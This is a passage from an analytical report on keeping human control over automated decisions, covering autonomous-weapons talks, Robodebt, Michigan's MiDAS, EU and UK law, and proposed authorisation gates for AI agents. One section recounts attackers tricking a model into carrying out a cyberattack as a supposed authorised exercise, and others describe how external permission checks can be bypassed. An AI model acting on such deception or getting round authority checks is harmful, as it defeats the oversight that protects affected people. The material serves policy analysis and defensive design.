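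A larger gap is that the directive regulates weapons, while software such as Maven recommends targets and attacks to people who then decide. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person has approved is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, however much software contributed to choosing them. The laws of war still apply to the strike, but the directive's review of autonomous weapons does not.

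For a time, Anthropic's terms set stricter limits on the use of Claude than the government did, barring its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not quickly. Its head of research said that it had depended on a single AI vendor and that fitting other models into classified systems took a lot of work. The dispute shows how a private company can gain practical authority over military policy without holding public office, whether or not one agrees with its limits.

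### The Geneva talks

An international rule could fill some of these gaps. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The experts nevertheless adopted their report by consensus that day, according to a UN transcript. They agreed on elements of an instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

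More than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as quoted by the Turkish news outlet Anews. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the convention's November review conference to begin negotiations.

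The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, but no state has committed to accepting that. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement" and compared it to a glass half full or half empty.

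### Whether the rules should bind

Supporters of a binding treaty point out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A commander can hardly judge whether an attack would be disproportionate without knowing where it will happen. The Red Cross therefore wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

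Supporters of a treaty also argue that national policies are too easy to change or waive, and that agreement will become harder once many armies depend on autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office warns that these weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it might limit how many such weapons states make, sell and lose.

The United States answers that the laws of war already govern these weapons, and prefers something closer to guidelines. Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. A good argument for it is that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, while a new rule could be obsolete within years or could forbid systems that protect civilians. American delegations argued in earlier talks that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate. A strict requirement for human approval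 could also disable defences against incoming missiles, although a treaty could exempt those defences.

Opponents can add that compliance would be hard to verify. The same drone might wait for approval during an inspection and attack without it after a software update, so states that obeyed the treaty could be at a disadvantage against those that cheated. Supporters can point to the convention's ban on blinding lasers, which states have largely respected even though it has no inspectors. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because armies had less to gain from blinding lasers than they now expect to gain from autonomy.

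The Minab case partly supports each side. UN investigators applied existing law and reached a finding against the United States, which suggests that the law can be applied to strikes planned with AI. But their finding did not force anyone to publish evidence or accept responsibility, and a new treaty would have the same problem unless states also agreed on how to enforce it.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike either. Such weapons are commonly defined as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, and American officials say that people made the final decisions in Iran. Governments could also regulate how people approve targets that software recommends. They could require a recent check of what a building is used for, a reviewer with access to sources outside the target record, and a log of what the approver saw. Technical checks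 that block a strike without proof of valid authority would help enforce such rules, but they would not detect whether the person with that authority had been misinformed.

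## Public decisions and the legal test of real human involvement

A benefits office rarely has to decide a claim in seconds. It can take a week, and it can usually correct a mistake later. But claims are so numerous that large agencies have left more and more of the work to computers. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how this affected officials' discretion in the Netherlands.

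Dutch officials who awarded student grants once judged each applicant personally. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide the student could pay for his own education, and officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency's first computers, in the mid-1960s, stored records and printed letters, but each automated step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for every award, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and nobody assessed a case individually unless the student objected.

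Bovens and Zouridis call the first arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. In the second, a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that leads them. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases alone and the important staff are those who design it. Designers have discretion too, because they must turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. The designers of the student grant system, for example, chose a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone the rule covers, whereas an official's prejudice affected only the students she dealt with. Dutch politicians approved the spending and the changes to the regulations but never explicitly debated whether to move discretion from officials to designers.

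The change had advantages, since a program, unlike an official, can't look out of the window to see who has a car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. An official who presses a button may therefore provide neither the knowledge of the case that officials once had nor the consistency of a program.

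### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare benefits the government believed it had overpaid. It began in 2015 and compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual figures employers had given the tax office. If the two didn't match, the recipient had to go online and explain why. If she didn't, or if the department rejected her explanation, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and issued a demand for repayment of any benefit she would not have received at that income.

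Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the program spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. Under a hypothetical rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The program would demand A$2,600, and could add a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

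Staff could previously prevent such errors. Compliance officers used to contact recipients, read their files and require information from employers, according to extracts from the royal commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The new scheme was meant to remove these officers from most cases. In the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee said the department had largely outsourced the checking to recipients, who sometimes needed records from five years earlier. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's conclusion that in the first phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts.

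In January 2017 a whistleblower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that people had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims but also introduced a manual check. The check's usefulness depended on what the officer was free to do. An officer who only confirmed that the program had divided A$13,000 by 26 correctly would still have approved the false debt, because the fault was in the rule. Telephoning the employer could have revealed that the student's job ended in December.

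The department had early warning of that fault. A pilot had indicated that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, which based benefits on income in each fortnight. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining too, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman's office concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time. The arithmetic was correct, but the conclusion did not address whether the department had enough information to claim a debt at all.

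In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on an appeal tribunal, ruled that averaging a person's income could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings to a higher level, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at his level, so other recipients could not easily learn of his rulings.

The scheme stopped in mid-2020, after the government's chief legal adviser found fault with it and the Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The royal commission says it had become apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Based on figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about 81% of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after that point. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled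 debts of A$1.75 billion. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The cabinet committee that approved Robodebt in March 2015 had the authority to refuse it but lacked the information to judge it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The text given to ministers did not mention averaging and promised that the way the department assessed income would not change, so they could have read all of it without learning what they were approving.

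The anti-corruption commission found that one senior official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people referred to it, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported on 16 conduct inquiries, 12 of which found breaches. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) summarises the taskforce's view that no single person was accountable for the scheme. Some senior staff had passed unmanageable amounts of work to junior colleagues, then used that as an excuse for missing the risks.

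The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent law on automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. According to an April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily, nothing had changed on either point. Carney judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the other reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons governments build such schemes.

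### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system also compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and it could spread earnings evenly over three months, so that income appeared in weeks when a person had none. Unlike Robodebt, it then accused people of fraud. It sent them a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and gave them ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If a person did not reply, the system could make a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

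The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a bill for $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first heard of the accusation when this happened, after the period for an ordinary appeal had passed.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those, nearly 10,000, were also wrong. The cases that reached staff may have been different from the start, so the comparison does not show that staff halved the error rate. Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove, so an employee who looked only at the records had no proof of the main fact she had to establish.

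The accused and their lawyers did much to expose the errors. They filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. Michigan's auditor general criticised the agency in 2016. The state replaced the agency's director in January 2017, and the agency completed its own review that year. The Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022 that the people affected could seek damages from the state. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after the system's launch.

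Michigan's legislature also prohibited fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must now examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. Enforcing that rule requires determining whether the employee did so or merely approved the computer's result, a problem European law has dealt with the longest.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

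Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a demand to repay benefits would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

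Under guidance that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so an employer could not escape it by having somebody just click "approve". A person who routinely applies a program's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The child-welfare call workers who overrode mistaken scores would probably pass this test, but the Dutch official with the button would fail it.

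The regulators' test closely resembles the conditions for meaningful oversight, except that it leaves out time. An official can have authority, competence and a complete file, but if she has 300 decisions to make in a morning, she can't consider the data in any of them. A regulator could treat that as a failure to consider the data, but would need the organisation's staffing figures as well as its written procedure.

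The automated system and the person who decides often belong to different organisations. In Germany, a bank refused a woman's loan application after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for how likely she was to repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decisions, but the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had reached the score.

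In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the credit agency SCHUFA's position in case C-634/21. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from people with low scores. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because Article 22 would not cover the agency and the bank could not explain the decision.

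The SCHUFA test is based on what determined the outcome in practice rather than on the bank employee's formal right to decide. It does not require proof that the employee was careless. Suppose a conscientious loan officer examines every file and refuses 98% of applicants with low scores because the score is nearly always right. Her colleague refuses the same 98% without opening the files. It would be hard to tell the two apart from their approval records, but the difference may not matter under the test, since the score could count as the decision in both cases. The loan officer might find that unfair, but the applicant gains a right to question the organisation that built the score.

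The Court did not define "strongly". A bank that follows a low score in 60% of cases could be exercising judgement, or it could be applying a second automatic rule that approves anyone with enough savings. In a later case, in February 2025, the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. That should make it easier to find out which the bank is doing.

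Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That proposal is separate from the amendment of the AI Act described below.

### Britain's definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with four new articles that came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

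The Act turned a phrase from guidance into law, but it also made automation easier. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits apply mainly to sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity.

Both the British and the European rules create an incentive to involve a person only nominally, because an organisation that admits to full automation must provide these safeguards, while one that puts a person in the process can claim to be exempt. Suppose two councils use the same program to refuse housing support. The first automates the decision, tells applicants so and offers a human review. The second pays someone to approve each refusal in ten seconds, and offers applicants neither notice nor review. If a court accepts that approval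 as meaningful human involvement, the second council's applicants have fewer rights under these rules than the first's. The definition of "meaningful" therefore determines whether the law discourages or rewards token approval.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the product as well as the decision. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

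The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who receives public benefits or must repay them, assessing people's creditworthiness, and running safety components of electricity supply. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

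None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The duties for the uses listed above now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. Some articles published this year wrongly state that the duties took effect on the original date.

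Article 14 requires that a system enable people to oversee it, which is easier to inspect than whether they do. A manufacturer can demonstrate a stop button, an explanation screen and a warning about automation bias. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect a warning to help much. Programmers who were told in their instructions that the supplied checks were incomplete still missed most of the hidden defects. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to plant errors and count how many they find.

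The Act might also fail to cover the two systems that did so much harm in Australia and Michigan. It excludes software that only carries out rules defined entirely by people, such as dividing an annual income by 26, as the Australian system did. MiDAS, the Michigan system, relied heavily on fixed logic and might also be excluded. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any sophistication.

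### When oversight becomes an alibi

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued that laws requiring such oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machines, stressing that officials may depart from a machine's advice, and requiring human input to be meaningful. All three assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Green reads the research as showing that they mostly cannot, and that explanations and training have not reliably helped.

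Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none. When critics call an algorithm inaccurate or unfair, a government can promise that an official will make the final decision. The promise weakens the objection, and the algorithm goes into use with its faults uncorrected. If it harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

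The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the official's position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technical system's reputation, although she had little control over what the system did. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were using.

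Robodebt fits this argument only partly. Its promoters removed the official from the process and told ministers that nothing would change, so they did not need an official's approval to make the scheme look acceptable. With no employee to take the blame, the burden fell first on recipients, who had to disprove debts that nobody had checked. Michigan's 22,589 cases handled partly by staff are better evidence for Green, because 44% of the findings were still wrong. But they do not show that results were worse with staff involved than with the software alone.

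Green's critics can also accept his evidence about error rates and still want a named official. They can argue that naming one gives the citizen someone to write to, gives a court someone to question, and obliges the agency to state reasons that a person is prepared to defend. Abiri (2026) supports part of this argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He argues that accuracy alone doesn't make people accept a decision as rightful. They also need to see who made the rules, understand the reasons and have access to a credible review. He writes that algorithmic rule becomes "governance by no one" without these conditions.

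An appeal can also correct errors that the first reviewer missed. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and the official who signs the letters catches only five of the mistakes. If 40 of the remaining 95 people appeal, and an appeals officer who sees their payslips corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, the agency fixes 36 more. The appeals officer does better because the claimants bring information that the program never had. But if the letters are unintelligible, or go to accounts that nobody opens, perhaps five people will appeal, and about 90 wrong refusals will stand despite the official's signature.

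Some people won appeals against their Robodebt debts, but each win cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept applying the same rule to others. Appeals give citizens influence over a system-level bureaucracy only if someone reports the results to the designers and someone is obliged to suspend the rule when the results show that it is wrong. Bovens and Zouridis proposed publishing the decision rules and having parliament review them, so that designers would have to account for their choices.

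This also affects whose name should be on the letter. An official who can't see the evidence or refuse the program's proposal is poorly placed to explain the decision and easy to blame for it. If the letter had also named whoever approved the averaging rule, a recipient who asked why the department had invented income for her would have reached someone who could change the outcome.

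## Proposals for keeping the decision human

A letter that names the author of a rule helps people challenge a decision after it has harmed them. Six other kinds of proposal aim to keep people in charge earlier, before or while a machine acts. One decision on the invented grid shows how they differ.

The software may disconnect the harbour district, home to 100,000 of the country's 20 million people, if that would keep the rest of the grid running. The district uses 120 megawatts. In a fast emergency, a power station fails and the software has a fifth of a second to act. In a slow one, an overloaded transmission line will disconnect itself in ten minutes, and neighbouring lines will probably follow.

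### A gate that stops when nobody answers

Burak Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute identifies a gap in American policy, which requires human judgement over the use of force but provides no mechanism to guarantee it. A weapon could complete an attack before its supervisor could react. An enemy could also trick the AI into acting as if it had permission. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on about thirty organisations, which an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had tricked a model into treating the operation as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of the attack.

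Oktenli's design has three parts. A mechanism outside the AI, ideally anchored in hardware that the AI does not control, checks the AI's authority to act. Before a grave action, the system waits a limited time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. How much the AI may do alone depends on the stakes, so a drone might reposition itself freely but need a person's approval to attack near civilian infrastructure.

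Other designers support the outside check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but treats training only as a first filter because it offers no guarantee. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a checker that applies fixed rules and refuses any action they don't cover, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past the checker.

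Oktenli also warns that individually harmless steps can add up to serious harm. Scaling autonomy to the stakes does little to prevent this, because each low-stakes step could still pass on its own. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more suitable check, which evaluates each step in light of what the agent has already done.

The pause works well in the slow emergency, because an engineer has ten minutes to ask whether another district could be disconnected instead, and to warn the hospital. In the fast emergency, nobody can approve the disconnection within a fifth of a second, so the gate always aborts it and the whole country may lose power. If a national blackout would last as long as the district's, aborting is the better default only when the grid would have collapsed in fewer than one in 200 such cases. A national blackout would probably last longer, which further weakens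 the case for aborting.

Missile defence is less clear-cut. Suppose a battery protects 50 soldiers and detects something that is either a missile that would kill them all or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If the battery never misses, holding fire loses fewer lives on average only when fewer than one in 26 alarms are real. The proportion could be that low in a war with thousands of friendly flights and few enemy missiles, but it could change within a day. A commander can choose the default each morning, but this sets a rule in advance rather than approving each shot.

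A system that lacks approval for an action has alternatives to blocking it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists modifying the action, switching to a fallback and escalating to a person. On the grid, the fallback could be an ordinary relay that disconnects customers in the order the committee chose. In *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, Morrison and Whiteside (2026) propose a scheme that similarly must never block a safety function, although it refuses a consequential command from an AI agent unless a named person has signed for that exact action.

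Someone then has to decide which actions are safety functions. If the software's supplier labelled every fast disconnection a safety function, the exception would cover the actions that people are least able to review. Oktenli's essay reports no trial, and its examples are attacks, where wrongly holding back is usually safer than wrongly acting.

### Checking authority where the action takes effect

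Das (2026), in *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet*, proposes a faster check that needs no person at the moment of action. It works in four steps:

1. Software prepares an action that cannot yet take effect.
2. A separate, protected system checks who is asking, for what purpose, and whether anyone has withdrawn permission.
3. If the action passes, the protected system issues a single-use permission for that exact action.
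4. The last component that can still stop the action compares it with the permission and refuses if they differ.

Similarly, a payment card's chip produces a code that is valid for only one transaction. The check is meant to stop software with general access to a system from using it for something nobody authorised. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) applies the idea to grids and factories. Permission to open one breaker must not work on another, and permission to set a pressure of 8 bar must not allow 18 bar.

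Slow work, such as writing policy and assessing risk, happens beforehand. Operators can also approve a range of devices and values until a set time, but each action still goes through the final check. Das estimates that this check would usually take less than five milliseconds, well within the time available in the fast emergency. Emergency protection stays outside the scheme, so the relays could still disconnect the district without permission. The check would apply when the balancing software selected the district for disconnection.

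Das identifies several ways the check could fail. An old maintenance connection might open the same breaker without going through the check. A component cut off from the network might not receive word that someone had withdrawn permission. An engineer under pressure might switch the system to a mode that flags unapproved actions but still lets them through. To address that last risk, Das proposes making every such change explicit and recording who made it, which discourages the shortcut but doesn't prevent it.

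The strict version also blocks an action when the checking system fails, so it has the same weakness as Oktenli's gate when inaction is dangerous. In a further draft, Das proposes letting risky but necessary actions proceed under stricter controls.

The scheme is largely untested. In another draft, Das (2026) cites a working demonstration in a test environment but cautions that results in real use may differ. All these documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can write one, and they have "no formal status", according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page. Das, an independent inventor, describes the idea as patent-pending and so may have a financial interest in its adoption.

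### Who writes the conditions

*When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) leaves this choice to whoever deploys the system. A technology provider, a company or a public authority could set the conditions, alone or jointly. Das argues that a country could rent computing power abroad and still control which actions take effect, by running only the much smaller system that grants permission. The country would still depend on the foreign provider's prices and continued service. On the invented grid, the ministry could refuse every permission, but the grid would then have no balancing software.

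A machine that checks whether the conditions of a person's rule are met can carry out that person's decision only if the rule leaves none of the decision to software. Suppose the minister allows the software to disconnect the harbour district for up to two hours when the grid's frequency falls below 49 hertz, provided that every registered medical site there has backup power. She has decided when the district loses power, and a machine can verify each condition. If her rule instead allows disconnection whenever the software predicts a collapse, the software determines when the district loses power, and the machine can verify only that the software made the prediction.

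Programmers may misread even a precise rule when they turn it into code, as happened with the Dutch student grants. The ministry could reduce this risk by writing down what should happen in 200 invented emergencies and comparing its answers with the program's output. It would also need the power to change the program without the supplier's consent.

The check would not have protected the dialysis clinic that the software had listed as a warehouse. The permission would have matched the breaker, the time and the rule, but the rule relied on a wrong record. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, a system can enforce a rule perfectly without tracking the reasons for it.

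### Deciding beforehand and answering afterwards

The Space Review's essay on satellites calls for a fuller set of institutions around such rules. It focuses mainly on software that allocates scarce capacity in a crisis, for example by deciding which military unit stays connected or which hospital network keeps working. It also discusses Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, and argues that no process with a person in the loop could keep up with the number of choices needed in a crisis.

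The essay proposes that governments write three requirements into contracts. Suppliers would have to keep records that explain each important decision. Governments and companies would agree in peacetime on priorities, when someone may override them, and how to compensate companies that lose revenue. A named official would have the legal power to order or override an allocation in a declared emergency, and would be accountable for using it.

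For the harbour district, parliament could decide in spring which areas lose power first, for how long, and what residents receive in return. The head of the grid company could be the named official. The emergency itself would move too fast for her to intervene, but she could take the district off the list an hour earlier, when a storm is approaching and the hospital reports that its generator is under repair. Her power to override is useful mainly in the hours before an emergency, so such news needs to reach her without her having to ask.

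The record of a disconnection should include the software's input data and confidence level, the options it evaluated and their scores, and the software version. Investigators could then tell a bad rule from bad data. In the clinic's case, they would find the warehouse code after one disconnection and could search for similar errors elsewhere.

Learned software is harder to explain. Scores of 0.8 for the harbour and 0.6 for an industrial estate show which the software ranked higher, but not whether there was a good reason for the ranking. The essay warns against using a second model to explain the choice afterwards, because the result would be "a plausible account rather than a true one".

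The essay's best precedents are binding schemes that already give some telecommunications users priority in emergencies. They show that governments and companies can agree in advance on an order of priority. The essay reports no trial of its decision records, and a record helps the public only if someone outside the organisation can demand it. The Pentagon's unpublished report on the school in Minab shows how easily an institution can withhold its findings.

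### Keeping overseers able to oversee

Even with rules and records, people still make the slow decisions, and they may be tired or out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to keep them alert and skilled. Some deliberately make approval harder. For example, an engineer might have to write down which district she would disconnect before she sees the software's choice, which makes her less likely to accept it by default. She might also have to answer an on-screen question about what evidence would change her mind.

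This friction suits the slow emergency. If the engineer takes two minutes to form her own view, she has eight left to compare it with the software's and act. Demanding the same effort for all 6,000 adjustments in an ordinary hour would be a mistake, because she would soon write anything just to dismiss the question. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want agents to handle routine work within set limits and to present related actions together for review. They cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company competing for customers may be reluctant to add friction.

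Other measures depend less on the engineer's willpower. Employers can use breaks and shifts to limit how long she watches, and rotate her between tasks before her attention fades. She should not benefit from approving the actions she reviews, and employers should not set targets that punish her for taking time. Employers can also plant errors to test her attention, and give her a break or more training if she misses one.

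To prevent loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that experts retrain. Rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task can serve the same purpose. Grid engineers could balance a simulated network by hand, in some drills where disconnecting the district is right and others where it is a mistake. New recruits would need more of this practice than experienced staff, because they have no earlier skill to maintain.

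Practice need not take much staff time. If 50 engineers each spend four hours a month on drills, the total is 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. An engineer who might face a real decision about the district once in three years could face four simulated ones a month, or 144 in that time.

The drills would not show that 50 people could run the whole national grid by hand, so the ministry would need to find out how large a network they could manage. It might start by running a small region manually when demand is low. If the staff could supply only hospitals, water and half of all homes, the minister would at least know the effect of switching off the software.

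Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures in a position paper and ask others to evaluate them. Nobody has shown that all of them together keep supervisors of AI agents skilled over several years. Drills should also include faulty machine recommendations, because manual practice alone may not teach people to catch them.

### Machines review and people handle exceptions

Another way to protect people's attention is to let a machine check everything and send only doubtful cases to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that human approval works best when the agent's actions are first checked against a policy and a person reviews only selected ones, with the relevant context in view.

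A machine that averages its checks can allow an action even when one check fails. Suppose it rates three risks of disconnecting the district from 0 to 1 and allows the action if the average is below 0.4. The forecast and the breaker each score 0.1, but the register of medical sites is out of date and scores 0.9. The average is about 0.37, so the machine allows the action. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) would prevent this by making essential checks mandatory, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for one failure.

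Under the same proposal, a failed check still stands after the case goes to a person. A qualified reviewer must either resolve the problem or take responsibility under a policy that allows it, and the system records who did so and why. In the slow emergency, the engineer could call the district's clinics to confirm that they have backup power. The machine would then repeat its checks before acting, in case conditions had changed during the calls. In the fast emergency, she has no time to resolve anything, so the system still needs a fallback.

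The arrangement could also fail when the grid most needs it. The six reviewers in the earlier storm example can check 240 cases an hour. In an ordinary hour the software makes 6,000 adjustments, so if the machine flags 1%, the reviewers receive 60 cases. In a storm the software makes 12,000 adjustments an hour, and more of the readings are unusual. If the machine then flags 5%, the reviewers receive 600 cases. The operator then has to let some cases wait, approve them unread or loosen the checks, and it should decide which before the storm.

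People also see only what the machine flags, so the operator still has to sample unflagged actions to catch errors that pass the checks. Existing evidence supports automatic review as a filter for some kinds of command, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement in a control room. The arrangement may also worsen the loss of skill, because reviewers would no longer see ordinary cases and might forget what normal looks like.

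### Slowing the system or refusing to automate

All the arrangements so far leave the machine's speed unchanged. The remaining option is to slow the machine down, or not to automate a decision until an adequate check exists. Ben Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, which would allow them to decide against automating.

Oktenli rejects slowing weapons to human speed because it would give an advantage to an enemy who does not slow down. Das argues more generally that faster computation calls for faster enforcement, not for having a person review every action. Oktenli's objection is serious in combat, but it doesn't apply where no enemy would gain from the delay, such as when a benefits office takes a week to consider an accusation of fraud.

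Engineers can prepare the grid so that it needs less sudden action, though they cannot slow a falling frequency by changing the software's settings. A battery would have to deliver 20 megawatt-hours to supply the harbour district's 120 megawatts for ten minutes. If the failed power station left a shortage of no more than 120 megawatts, the battery could cover it automatically, and the country would in effect be paying to give an engineer ten minutes to decide whether to disconnect the district. Trading pauses also give people in markets time to decide, at a lower cost.

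Some failures would be too large for any affordable battery. The ministry could then bar learned software from choosing which districts to disconnect in an emergency and rely on simple relays with a fixed list. This would be less efficient, because the relays might disconnect the whole harbour when half would have been enough. But engineers could read, test and change the list without the software's supplier.

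Refusing automation also preserves the power to withdraw, because people keep doing the work. But people make mistakes too, so the ministry should compare their record with the software's before assuming that refusal is safer. It should also say what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise a temporary refusal could become permanent for no good reason, or end as soon as budgets tighten.

### How the proposals compare

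| Proposal | Speed | Volume | Unforeseen cases | Power to withdraw | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
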